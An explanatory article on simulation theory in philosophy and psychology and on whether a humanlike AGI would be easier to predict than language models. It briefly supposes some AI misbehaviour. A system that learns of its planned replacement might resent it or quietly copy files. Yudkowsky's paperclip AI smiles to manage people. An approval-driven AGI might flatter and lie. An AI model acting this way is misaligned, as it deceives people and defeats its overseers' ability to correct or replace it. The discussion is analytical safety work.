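# Predicting a humanlike AGI by simulating it with one's own mind

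## What does it mean to predict another mind by using your own?

People often predict what someone will do by imagining themselves in that person's place and noticing what they would do. Philosophers and psychologists call this mental simulation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can work things out and get things done as broadly as people can. Some researchers argue that people could predict an AGI by mental simulation too, if it learned and decided by the principles of the human brain. They add that this would make it safer than today's AI systems, whose failures often surprise their users. Nobody has built such a machine.

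An employer has just turned Tom down for a job, and his friend Maya is deciding whether to visit him that evening. To predict whether he will want company, she considers what she knows. He thought the interview had gone well, he wanted the job so that he could live near his sister, and he has slept badly all week. Maya imagines believing and wanting these things herself, and getting the email at four in the afternoon with colleagues at the next desk. She then lets her own mind respond as if all this were real, and feels an urge to leave the office and speak to nobody until morning. She does not act on the urge but attributes it to Tom, so she stays at home.

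Simulation here means predicting another agent by running one's own decision-making on that agent's imagined situation, beliefs, wants and feelings. In *Simulation Theory* (2005), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes the decision-making system as being taken "off-line", so that it produces a pretend decision instead of an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example that shows the difference. Frank stands outside a café, wants a beer, believes the café sells beer, and goes in. Someone sitting at home who imagines Frank's thirst and beliefs reaches the same decision in pretence, but doesn't act on it.

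The last step, attribution, is easy to overlook because people do it so smoothly. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues give the example of Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and has just met Maria, an Italian. Most people can immediately predict that Sven will think Maria likes pasta. If they do this by simulation, they use their own reasoning to infer "Maria likes pasta" and must then attribute that belief to Sven. Without this step, they would come to believe it themselves.

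Maya could also have made her prediction without imagining anything. She may believe that people who lose something they had counted on tend to withdraw for a while, and remember that Tom went quiet for a day after failing his driving test. From this she can infer that he will probably want to be alone. This is theory-based prediction, which means predicting an agent from general beliefs about how such agents work, without putting oneself in its place. *Replication and Functionalism* (Heal 2003, first published in 1986) compares this stance to the way people view stars, clouds or geological formations, as complicated objects whose insides an observer has to guess at from outside. Theory-based prediction requires a lot of information about minds, whereas simulation requires much less because the predictor already has a working mind and can run it.

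The difference is clearest where no general rule applies. Robert Gordon, another philosopher, gives an example in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*. The rule "people tend to avoid puddles" is enough to predict that a pedestrian will step round a puddle, but Gordon says he has no rule for whether a sprinter in a hundred-metre race will step round one or run through it. To predict that, he weighs his own wish to stay dry against his own wish to win, taking into account details such as whether the run is a practice or the real race. He suspects that even the rule about pedestrians came from his own dislike of wet feet, since he has never studied how people behave around puddles.

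In practice people mix the methods. Goldman describes a predictor who first simulates what he would do himself, then adjusts for known differences between himself and the other person. Maya might notice that her urge to be alone is typical of her, recall that Tom is more sociable than she is, and go round at eight after all.

Later writers have found this idea in David Hume and Adam Smith. Gordon and Heal proposed the modern version in separate papers in 1986, and Goldman took it up in 1989. They were arguing against the prevailing view that people predict one another using an unspoken psychological theory. How much of everyday prediction is simulation remains in dispute, but the argument about AGI depends only on the weaker claim that people can predict this way when they try.

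### Imagining oneself and imagining the other

"Putting yourself in Tom's place" is ambiguous. Maya might imagine losing the job herself and ask how she would feel. Or she might try to imagine being Tom, with his beliefs about what the job meant, his taste for company and his habit of making jokes when he is upset. Psychologists call these the imagine-self and imagine-other perspectives. They can give opposite answers, and someone who takes the imagine-self perspective may not notice that she has ignored how Tom differs from her.

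On Gordon's account, people normally begin by imagining themselves. He argues that someone predicting another person's behaviour should keep her own beliefs and desires by default and change them as the need arises. Discarding them all would lose useful information, since most people also see the puddle and dislike wet feet, while keeping them all would leave her unable to allow for any difference between herself and others. There are a few standing exceptions to the default. Someone with a toothache, for example, does not expect the people around her to act as if their teeth hurt. Gordon calls the starting point projecting *onto* the other person, and with enough corrections it becomes projecting *into* that person's point of view. Projection without a qualifier usually means the uncorrected sort, the assumption that another agent thinks, wants or chooses as one does oneself.

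How fully anyone can take on another person's psychology is a separate question. *Virtual Reality Not for "Being Someone" but for "Being in Someone Else's Shoes"* discusses the work of the philosopher Peter Goldie, who criticized attempts to do this but did not criticize imagining oneself in the other person's circumstances.

*Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress* (Gouveia, Janvier and colleagues, 2017) compared the two perspectives in cancer care, where accuracy matters. The researchers interviewed parents of children with cancer and asked them to record what they had been thinking and feeling at particular moments of the interview. Actors then re-created parts of three interviews on video. The researchers showed the video to 29 staff in a cancer unit and 34 nursing students. They told some viewers to imagine how they would feel in the same situation,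 and others to imagine how each parent felt. They stopped the video at 18 points, and the viewers wrote down what they thought the parent was thinking or feeling.

Viewers who imagined themselves scored 53% on matching the parents' own reports, and viewers who imagined the parents scored 56%. In a group of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the viewers who imagined themselves reported more distress, averaging 3.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.5 for the others.

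The study is a weak test of the distinction because the instructions only partly changed what people focused on. Both groups said they had concentrated about equally on the parents' feelings, but they differed in how much they had also dwelt on their own. Across both groups, viewers who dwelt more on their own feelings tended to be somewhat less accurate, though the link was modest and was not statistically significant in one of the four analyses. This fits Gordon's view that people start from themselves and correct as they go, whatever instructions they have received.

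Moving from oneself to the other changes only the inputs. Maya can swap her taste for solitude for Tom's taste for company, but the mind that then turns those inputs into a decision is still hers. She is relying on Tom's mind to work in roughly the same way. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, makes the reliance vivid with a fantasy about hearts. If she could unhook her own heart, feed it the pretend input of three flights of stairs and read off 120 beats a minute, she could predict what the same climb would do to somebody else's heart, provided that the two hearts were relevantly similar. (Heal herself prefers a different account of simulation, on which the question is not one about inner mechanisms at all.)

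A mind's architecture corresponds to the heart's structure. It consists of the mechanisms the mind uses to learn and make decisions, as distinct from what it has learned. Tom and Maya have learned many different things, and Maya can correct for the differences she knows about. They share an architecture because they belong to the same species. An AI system doesn't have to share it, and AI systems vary considerably in how closely their architectures resemble a human's.

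### Brain-like AGI and language models

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI that learns and decides by principles similar to the brain's. His *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that engineers have not yet invented. "Model-based" means the system learns a model of the world, a set of expectations about what leads to what, and uses it to try out plans in thought before acting. "Reinforcement learning" means the system receives scores for what happens to it and comes to favour plans that it expects to score well.

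The reward function does the scoring. According to Byrnes, the human reward function consists of innate drives and scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. He places it mainly in and around the hypothalamus and brainstem, small, evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain. He traces every human desire, including the desire for justice, back to it, either directly or through learning. He supports this with the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games by planning with a learned model. If its programmers had always set the reward to zero, he notes, it would have made random moves forever, since it would have had no basis for choosing one plan over another.

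A brain-like AGI would also have a reward function, but it could be very different from a person's, because the architecture does not determine what the reward function contains. Byrnes describes a slot in the source code where the programmers "can put whatever they want." They might put in something like human drives, which would make the AGI humanlike as well as brain-like, or something that no animal has ever had.

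Some of the neuroscience behind this picture is disputed. Byrnes holds that the cortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns nearly everything it knows, with almost nothing built in. He lists evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides among those who would strongly disagree. If they are right, a machine could copy the brain's learning method and still lack much of what people are born with. Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent version of such a machine is five to twenty-five years away, but allows that it could take more or less time.

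The AI systems that most people know, language models, have a different origin. Developers train them first to predict text and then to act as assistants or agents. In the first stage, the model processes enormous quantities of human writing, a fragment at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, and training adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the fragment that actually came next. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can write by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

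Byrnes thinks that language models' abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, and that this kind of imitation is unlike anything in biology. A child who hears her father swear at the traffic learns to expect him to swear, but whether she swears herself depends on what she wants and what she thinks will happen if she does. In the first stage of a language model's training, the same adjustment that teaches it to expect a sentence also teaches it to produce that sentence.

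The word "overwhelmingly" is debatable, since developers now put a great deal of effort into the reinforcement stage. But that stage acts on a system that has already learned its habits from text, whereas a child's drives are active before she knows any words. So a language model can produce very human sentences without having learned to produce them as a human does. A person who simulates the speaker of those sentences is assuming that the machinery behind them is humanlike, and the sentences alone are not enough evidence for that.

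### Ability, failure and choice

People who call an agent predictable may mean that they know what it can do, how it will fail, or what it will choose. With Tom, these kinds of knowledge almost always go together. Maya knows roughly what he can manage in a bad week, what he is likely to forget, and whether he will ring his parents or hide the news from them.

With a machine, someone can be good at predicting what it can do, how it will fail, or what it will choose, and have no idea about the other two. Suppose someone has to forecast how an AGI would run a small company. They might need to predict whether it could negotiate a lease, whether its bookkeeping errors would be like a tired clerk's slips or would include invented suppliers, and whether it would pay the staff or the bank first if cash ran short. Similarly, a user who is surprised when a language model gets an easy question wrong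 has misjudged how it fails, but may still know quite well which requests it will refuse.

Simulation is best at predicting choices, because it takes beliefs and wants as inputs and produces a decision. It can sometimes predict a failure, but only if the predictor would fail in the same way, as when Maya guesses that a clause in Tom's contract will confuse him because it confuses her. It is worst at predicting ability. A chess player who imagines playing his opponent's side finds the best move he can, which may not be the best move she can find. This weakness also affects predictions of choices, because an agent chooses among the options it can see. Someone who knew exactly what an AGI wanted could still fail to predict its choice if the AGI had noticed an option the person had not.

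## Why might a humanlike AGI be easier to foresee than other AI?

If an AGI learned and decided as people do, and had similar innate drives, people could try to predict it the way Maya predicts Tom. The argument that this would make it safer runs as follows:

1. People predict one another partly by simulation.
2. Simulation works between people because they share an architecture.
3. A humanlike AGI would share that architecture too.
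4. People could therefore foresee a humanlike AGI's choices by simulation, even in situations where nobody had seen it act.
5. Language models do not share the architecture, so simulation is a poor guide to what they will do.
6. A humanlike AGI would therefore have a safety advantage over a language model of similar ability.

The argument is appealing mainly because simulation could help people predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose a company has watched an AI system carry out ten thousand routine jobs, and the system then comes across an email about the company's plan to replace it next month. The records contain no similar case, so staff who rely on them alone have to guess which past behaviour is relevant. If the system were humanlike, they could also imagine how they would react to learning of their own dismissal. They might expect the system to resent the decision, appeal to the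 manager, or quietly copy files. Some of these reactions are alarming, but the staff could prepare for them.

Few people deny that people sometimes simulate one another, but the other steps need more defence. A shared architecture clearly helps, but the argument works only if it is enough, or nearly enough, once the predictor has the right inputs. The step about language models is a comparison, and people can predict a language model without simulating it, by testing it thousands of times and forming general beliefs about it. The conclusion also assumes that people who foresee a harmful choice can do something about it.

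The writers who have defended parts of this argument variously had in mind a copy of one person's brain, a system that reasons in human ways, and a system with human drives. One of the clearest statements of why similarity matters comes from a writer who was warning people not to simulate AI at all.

### Yudkowsky on empathic inference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, discusses how people predict one another in *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He says that people predict something as complicated as another person's brain by simulating it with their own, not by working through it neuron by neuron. He calls this empathic inference. The predictor doesn't need to understand the machinery that produces the result, because she has a working copy of it.

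Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary reason why people can predict a humanlike mind by simulating it with their own. Human minds were the only ones our ancestors had to predict in detail. He also argues that human minds are very alike underneath because people reproduce sexually. A child's genes come from two parents, so if complicated mental machinery differed from person to person, the parts a child inherited would not fit together.

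In a companion essay, *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky goes further and calls this the only way to simulate a brain. He argues that someone who studied people as she might study gravity or a car, building a theory from nothing, would die before she found a good hypothesis. That is probably too strong for everyday prediction, since Maya can also base her prediction on how Tom reacted to failing his driving test. But such rules of thumb come from familiar cases, so his point is stronger when the situation is new.

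He concludes that the method misleads people about minds built in other ways. It fails for minds that feel emotions the predictor has never felt, or that lack emotions she would feel. He compares this to trying to picture what an alien that grew up in four spatial dimensions sees, which a human visual cortex cannot do however hard the person tries. His example of something with no emotions at all is natural selection, which still builds complex machines. He says biologists have worked since the 1960s to stop one another from reasoning about evolution as if it were a person, and he has been arguing against the same habit in discussions of AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how users of today's AI systems treat them as having minds, intentions or emotions similar to their own, and how decades of science fiction have encouraged this.

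Supporters of humanlike AGI respond to this warning by arguing that if simulation fails because the machine is unlike us, people should build one that is like us. This does not follow from the warning alone, because simulation could fail for fairly similar minds as well as very alien ones. Yudkowsky says that simulation works between humans "more or less", but his essays do not settle how far a mind can differ from the human pattern before simulation fails.

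He also notes that an AI could predict people even if they couldn't predict it. A person has to use her own brain as the model because she can't quickly rewire it. A program could keep its model of a person separate from its own thinking, so it might predict people very well without resembling them or having the sympathy that he thinks grew out of empathy in humans. He imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and displays a smile because smiling makes people easier to manage. A person who tried to predict this AI by imagining why she herself would smile would get it wrong.

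### A copy of one person

The machine most like a human would be a whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a person's brain, turn the scan into a computer model and run it. If they did this to Tom and it worked perfectly, the emulation would have his beliefs, wants and personality. Maya could predict it as she predicts Tom, while allowing for its knowledge that it is running on a computer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this route in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, report three reasons he gave for thinking it safer than the alternatives:

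- People could reason about emulations with the empathy and understanding they use on one another, and emulations could reason about people in the same way.
- Emulations should inherit human motives and values.
- The work would need so much investment in scanning equipment that other people would see it coming.

Only the first of these arguments is about foreseeing choices. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all of them. People may not be able to reason about an emulation that thinks much faster than they do. Human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power. Researchers might also use crude simulations to speed up work on the next generation, which would leave less warning. But Mineault and colleagues add that emulation only has to be safer than the other routes to AGI, which is an easier standard to meet.

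According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought that emulation would probably reduce the risk when machine intelligence first arrived, but that the overall effect was unclear because a second transition would follow. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) explains that AI that programmers design from scratch could eventually become more powerful than any emulation, so people would still have to face it later.

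Eth favours emulation anyway, partly because an emulation would resemble a person, so psychologists and psychiatrists could screen it for antisocial tendencies with methods they already have. He also hopes that emulations of able and ethical people, thinking faster than anyone alive, would make the later transition safer.

The obstacle is building a humanlike AGI. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate that mapping the connections in a whole human brain with electron microscopes would cost between 20 and 59 trillion dollars. At the fastest imaging rate they found, it would take about 50,000 microscopes a decade. Newer optical methods could make mapping a mouse brain roughly a thousand times cheaper if they eliminate manual checking of the images. Researchers also disagree about how accurate the result would have to be. MIT's McGovern Institute quotes a researcher named Brown, who sees no scientific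 consensus on what "good enough" means, and Davy Deng, a doctoral student who thinks the most promising path begins with a small worm.

Inaccurate emulations are therefore likely to come first. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that a cruder technique would produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before anyone achieved a faithful copy. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that partial emulations would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities along the way. A distorted copy would be especially hard to simulate well, because Maya would recognise Tom's voice and jokes and go on predicting him as usual, without knowing which part of him was missing.

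Mineault and colleagues also discuss a cheaper substitute, the "embodied digital twin". Researchers would train a model on recordings of brain activity and behaviour until it could predict what comes next, then give it a simulated body. This resembles the way developers train language models, with brain recordings in place of much of the text. Whether the model would work internally like a brain depends on how tightly the recordings constrain what it learns, which Mineault and colleagues consider difficult to evaluate. If the method worked, the distinction between humanlike AI and AI trained by imitation would be much less sharp than the six-step argument assumes.

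Even a very good simulation would drift away from the original. Mineault and colleagues compare brain activity to the weather, which forecasters can't predict in detail far ahead, though they can describe the climate. They suggest judging a simulated animal partly by whether observers can tell its behaviour from a real animal's. A simulated beaver would pass if it did the kinds of things beavers do, even if it didn't do exactly what a particular beaver would have done next. That is enough for many purposes, but a copy of Tom could be honest as often as Tom is and still make a different choice on an important occasion.

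### A system that reasons as people do

In 2023 the AI company Conjecture proposed a different kind of machine with a confusingly similar name, Cognitive Emulation, which was meant to reproduce human reasoning without copying human neurons. Its systems would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Developers could build them with neural networks or ordinary code, as long as nothing unexplained went on in the background.

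Conjecture was reacting against AI trained as one large black box. Users of GPT-3, an early language model, discovered many of its abilities long after its release and kept finding failures that nobody could explain. Conjecture hoped that a Cognitive Emulation would stay within the human range of ability and, when in doubt, would default to humanlike failures instead of completely unpredictable ones. As a demanding test, it suggested that someone should be able to replace the people in any scheme with Cognitive Emulations without drastically changing their behaviour.

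Conjecture argued that humanity has long experience of how people behave and where they go wrong, and that laws and institutions assume human limits. The proposal did not assume that people are inherently safe. One reader replied that humanity does not know how to build safe systems out of people either, citing the companies racing to develop AI. Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the design could produce humanlike failures.

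A Cognitive Emulation would be humanlike in its reasoning. Conjecture expected that developers could largely leave out emotions, values and desires, and that a user could then assign the system many different tasks. This makes simulation a poor way to predict its choices, because a person who imagined being the system would imagine desires that it did not have. Conjecture was relying mainly on theory-based prediction by developers who understood the parts they had put together. Conjecture itself contrasted this with whole brain emulation, where people might trust an emulation because they trusted the copying process, but the copy would still be a black box.

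*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) argues that if an AI system reasons and behaves in humanlike ways, users can easily build accurate mental models of it and can better simulate and predict what it will do. The paper presents this as a reason to want such systems and cites earlier research on collaboration, but its own experiment addressed a different question.

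Ying and colleagues define "humanlike" by behaviour. A human-level system gets as many answers right as people do, while a humanlike one also makes similar mistakes, is unsure about similar things, and gives answers that vary as they would across a human population. They point out that a system could do all this through internal processes quite unlike a person's.

A system might match people on a thousand test questions because it has learned what people tend to answer, and then answer an unfamiliar question differently. This possibility is a serious gap in the six-step argument, because unfamiliar questions are where people would most need simulation to work. The same gap exists when the evidence is a language model's humanlike sentences.

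Even checking whether an AI's behaviour is humanlike is difficult. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, on subjects such as morality, irony and social situations. On average, people's answers agreed with the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark that asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. That benchmark classed one remark as unsupportive, although people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. An AI system with a perfect score on that benchmark would match human judgement less well than its score suggests, so a developer who used the score to choose the most humanlike system could choose the wrong one.

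Developers who want the most capable system they can build have a reason to make it less humanlike, even if that makes it harder to predict. Ying and colleagues accept that reproducing human errors may be counterproductive in work such as proving theorems or predicting protein structures. Conjecture admitted that its own route to AGI would be slower.

### A system with human drives

In 2017 David Jilk and colleagues argued that anthropomorphic reasoning, which is usually a mistake when applied to AI, is appropriate for AGI modelled on the human brain. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes the benefit they saw, which is that people already know a great deal about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan a good training programme. For instance, developers who gave an AGI a drive for social approval would know from experience with children to watch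 for showing off, flattery and lies about things it had broken.

Much of that knowledge is theory. A parent may expect a praised child to show off without ever having imagined being the child. So Jilk and colleagues' argument could hold even if simulation worked badly on machines, provided that the drives had the same effects in a machine as in a person. In a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, Jilk called for an AGI that is brain-like throughout and that people raise much like a child. Seth Herd, one of his co-authors in 2017, no longer thinks such an approach would be enough.

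Bostrom took nearly the opposite view. According to Eth, he considered AGI based loosely on the brain the most dangerous of the main types. Its design would be messier than one worked out from scratch, and it would not automatically have the compassion that a copied person would have. In the article for The Conversation, Bostrom compared its developers to a student who can succeed by copying a classmate's exam answers without understanding the subject. He wanted developers to be able to prove theorems about how their system would behave. Jilk and colleagues replied that it will probably be hard to prove things about any type of AGI.

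Bostrom's objection is somewhat weaker now because the alternative to brain-inspired AI has changed. He was comparing it with AI that its programmers understood from first principles. Today's leading alternative is the language model, which developers train without that kind of understanding. A brain-like AGI could be as messy as Bostrom feared and still be no harder to understand than a language model.

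His point about missing compassion is harder to answer. Eth plots expected safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first as the design becomes more brain-like and messier, then rises steeply close to an exact copy, which carries human values with it. The curve illustrates his reasoning and isn't based on data, but prediction could follow a similar pattern. People would readily simulate a machine that had human curiosity, pride and a human way of talking. If it had no compassion, they would tend to attribute their own to it.

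Byrnes, whose account of the brain's reward function is the basis for the idea of a humanlike AGI, is more hopeful about new situations. He imagines hearing about whole brain emulations for the first time and being asked whether he cares about their welfare. He would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which thoughts triggered his innate feeling of care. He thinks an AGI with humanlike innate drives would have humanlike moral intuitions and apply them to an unfamiliar question in the same way. On this view, people would trust the AGI because they knew the drives behind its goals, even if they did not know the goals themselves.

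The case for humanlike AGI is partly that it would behave well. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes reasons that if people are able to bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AGIs probably are too. But an AGI could help bring about a good future and still surprise everyone. Two sisters with the same innate drives can think for years about whether to eat meat and reach opposite conclusions, and each may be astonished by the other's. Similarly, someone who knew an AGI's drives would have a good idea of which considerations would influence it, but might not know what it would decide.

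The small company in the earlier example is short of cash and has to pay either its staff or its bank first. If an emulation of Tom manages the company, Maya can work out what Tom would do, using everything she has learned about him over the years. If the manager is one of Conjecture's systems, she can expect its bookkeeping errors to look like a clerk's, but to predict whom it will pay first, she has to find out what goal its user gave it. If the manager is an AGI with human drives, she can expect the distress of the staff and the anger of the bank to affect it, but to predict its choice, she would need to know what it had come to want during a life unlike any human's.

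## What must two minds share for the prediction to come out right?

A forecast made by simulation can fail badly even when the two minds are nearly identical. Suppose Tom's old manager calls to offer him a poorly paid job and wants an answer before they hang up. Maya knows about the offer but not the deadline, and tries to predict whether Tom will accept. The probabilities below are invented.

| Who is choosing or predicting | Chance of accepting |
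|---|---|
| Tom, on the call | T = 0.65 |
| Maya, if she were on the same call with Tom's beliefs and wants | P = 0.60 |
| Maya, if she really had the week to decide that she imagines Tom has | I = 0.20 |
| Maya's forecast for Tom, after imagining that week at her kitchen table | F = 0.05 |

Her forecast is too low by 0.60, and the error is the sum of three differences:

T − F = (T − P) + (P − I) + (I − F)

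0.60 = 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.15

T − P is the difference between the minds, or how differently the two would choose in the same situation. P − I is the input error, which comes from imagining the wrong situation, beliefs or wants. I − F is the imagination gap, which exists because imagining a choice differs from facing it.

A shared architecture mainly reduces the difference between the minds, which is only 0.05 here. A perfect duplicate of Tom who made Maya's other two mistakes would still be wrong by 0.55. Maya would improve her prediction more by asking Tom how long he has to decide.

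Some differences can also be negative and cancel out others. If Maya had made the same input error but had also got carried away while imagining the offer and put Tom's chance of accepting at 0.60, her forecast would have been nearly right. A single correct forecast is therefore weak evidence that a simulation worked.

The imagination gap covers everything that happens between the imagined situation and the final forecast, including attribution. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, accept several of Heal's suggestions about what can go wrong there. A predictor who is furious because she thinks someone has erased her files may simulate an angry decision for somebody who is calm. Another predictor may search her memory for less time than someone making a real decision would, or discard her simulation's answer because a friend of the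 target has told her something different.

The equation holds for any values, so researchers cannot use it alone to tell which part caused a bad forecast. They can estimate T by watching many people in the situation, and P by putting the predictors in the same situation. Measuring I is much harder, because they would have to find out what a predictor wrongly imagined and then stage it. As a result, philosophers and psychologists had plenty to disagree about when they tried to explain why people mispredict one another.

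### The lottery tickets

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, used such mistakes to argue that people do not predict by simulation. An engineer who tests a model plane in a wind tunnel does not need to know why it shakes at a certain speed, because the model will shake anyway. Similarly, a simulation should reproduce a quirk in human decision-making even if nobody knows about it, but a theory that leaves out the quirk will give the wrong answer. Stich and Nichols concluded that when people fail to predict a quirk they have themselves, they are probably using a theory.

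Stich and Nichols's best-known case was an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer. She sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office, letting some buyers choose a ticket and handing one to others. Shortly before the game, she offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their tickets asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. When Stich and Nichols described the experiment to undergraduates, the students predicted no significant difference.

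Two defenders of simulation, Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris, blamed the students' wrong predictions on their inputs. The students had heard about both kinds of buyer within a minute or two, while each of Langer's buyers knew only one condition and had owned the ticket for days. Nichols and colleagues thought the objection was fair and designed an experiment to address it. They gave 30 people tickets for a $30 lottery and let half of them choose their ticket from three. After a five-minute grammar task, they asked each person to name a price for selling the ticket back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $6.29 on average, and the others asked for $1.60.

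The researchers then filmed an actor going through the procedure, once with a choice of tickets and once without. They showed each film to a separate group of just under 40 people and asked them to predict his price. The average prediction was $7.82 when he had chosen his ticket and $9.37 when he had not. A few predictions were absurdly high, and after the researchers removed all those above $15, the averages were $4.62 and $3.47. Neither difference was statistically significant. The same viewers predicted his answers to the grammar questions correctly 84% of the time.

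Nichols and colleagues argued that neither a difference in minds nor poor inputs could explain the viewers' error, because the viewers came from the same population as the ticket holders and had watched the whole event. But the viewers' trimmed averages did differ in the right direction, by $1.15 instead of the actual $4.69, so the experiment is better evidence that they underestimated the effect than that they missed it entirely.

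Kühberger, Perner and colleagues (1995), in *Choice or No Choice*, ran four experiments and could not reproduce the difference between chosen and unchosen tickets. They concluded that the effect depended on an unknown combination of factors and was a poor test of simulation. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that it did not matter how hard the effect was to produce, because their own ticket holders had shown it and the viewers had seen everything that could have caused it. This is a good reply if the original difference was real, but a result from 30 people is weak evidence of that after four failures to reproduce it.

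Another of Stich and Nichols's cases has held up less well. Shoppers who compared identical garments in a row strongly preferred the ones on the right, and few people expect they would do the same. Kühberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found that the preference appears only in one spatial arrangement, and that people could predict it correctly once they had enough detail to imagine the situation properly. The mistake in this case does seem to have been mostly input error.

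### People who mispredict themselves

Nichols, Stich and Leslie found stronger evidence in George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler's study of the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more once one owns it. Loewenstein and Adler let a university class examine a mug with the school's logo. They asked about half the students to imagine owning the mug and to say what price they would sell it for. They then gave everyone a mug and offered to buy it back for real money. In one group, the students predicted they would want $3.73 on average but actually wanted $5.40. Students who had made no prediction wanted $6.46.

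The predictor and the target were the same person, so there was almost no difference between the minds. There was also little room for input error, because the students had handled the mug and only had to imagine that it was theirs. The imagination gap therefore probably accounts for most of the $1.67. Nichols, Stich and Leslie took the result as evidence against simulation altogether. They argued that if people cannot pretend to own a mug, it is a mystery how simulation could produce so many correct predictions in everyday life.

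Heal's answer was that imagined beliefs and wants set off only the rational part of a person's thinking, while real ones also set off processes that are not rational. On her view, owning a mug does not make it a better mug, so the extra attachment an owner feels is not rational and a simulator will not feel it. Stich and Nichols objected that she counted as rational whatever people happened to predict correctly. They cited a story by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which two travellers each arrive at the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Asked who is more upset, 96% of people chose the man who missed his flight by five minutes. His extra distress seems no more rational than attachment to a mug, yet people predict it easily.

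In their 1997 paper, Stich and Nichols kept the rest of Heal's idea. They suggested that some mental mechanisms respond to real beliefs and wants but not to imagined ones, and that only experiments can show which mechanisms these are. They called this perhaps the most plausible version of simulation theory so far, but admitted that its supporters could explain away any failed prediction after the event. Supporters of the rival view can do the same by saying that the predictor's theory was incomplete.

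People can sometimes imagine their own decisions quite well. *Pretending not to know reveals a capacity for model-based self-simulation* used games such as Battleship to study how people act when they pretend not to know something, and concluded that they draw on a rich but simplified internal model of how they think. Such a model is partly a theory, so even self-prediction may mix simulation with theory.

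The imagination gap disappears if the predictor puts herself in the real situation. Stich and Nichols call this actual-situation simulation and regard it as uncontroversial. She can predict what a colleague will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789 by doing the sum herself, and she could predict how a drug will affect him by taking it. But the method is impractical for predicting how a neighbour will react to losing her house, since the predictor would have to lose her own. She can't use it to predict how an AGI would respond to being shut down, because she can't be shut down herself.

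### The missing chocolates

Josef Perner and Deborrah Howes designed an experiment in which wrong inputs could not explain a wrong prediction. *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* (Perner, 1994) describes the story they told to five- and six-year-olds. John tells Mary that he will put some chocolates in one of two places. While she is away, he puts them on, say, the top shelf. After he leaves, someone else moves them to the bottom shelf. John now wrongly believes he knows where they are.

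The children easily said where John thought the chocolates were. But many said that John would answer no if someone asked him whether he knew where the chocolates were. A child who had imagined being John, putting the chocolates on the shelf and going out to play, should have found both questions about equally easy. The children's correct answers about the shelf show that they had the right inputs.

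Gordon replied that the children might have thought John had doubts. Perner considered this unlikely, because younger children made the mistake more often and generally worry less about uncertainty. Harris objected to the wording of the questions. Perner and a colleague therefore tested 30 children of about five with clearer questions and picture cards showing the possible answers. This time 70% were right about where John would say the chocolates were, but only 33% were right about whether he would say he knew. Random guessing would have produced about 50%, so the children tended towards a particular wrong answer and were not just confused.

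Perner still thought simulation works well for following the content of someone's thoughts, such as the next move in a chess game or the conclusion of an argument. He thought it works less well for deciding whether the person knows something, believes it or is only pretending. Someone who imagines putting chocolates on a shelf is in much the same imaginative state in all three cases, so she has to add for herself which case it is. On this account, the children may have simulated correctly and made their mistake afterwards, in attribution. That makes the experiment less damaging to the argument about AGI, which mainly concerns what an agent will choose, though it would still matter whether an AGI was lying or mistaken.

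### Errors in a consistent direction

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, argued that the pattern of people's mistakes is more revealing than the fact that they make them, because a consistent error suggests that they are using a theory. She compared predicting people with predicting where a rubber ring will land after it leaves a spiral water slide. Someone who tests this carelessly with a scale model should make errors on both sides of the right answer. Many people draw a path that keeps curving in the direction of the slide, because they hold a false theory of motion.

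Saxe's example from childhood uses two dishes of beads, one with red and green beads and the other with only yellow. A four-year-old and an adult both watch someone move a bead from the mixed dish into a bag, but only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, children overwhelmingly say red. Children who attributed their own knowledge to the adult would have said green, and children who correctly simulated the adult's ignorance would have said that the adult did not know. Saxe concluded that the children were using a false rule, that people who do not know something must be wrong about it.

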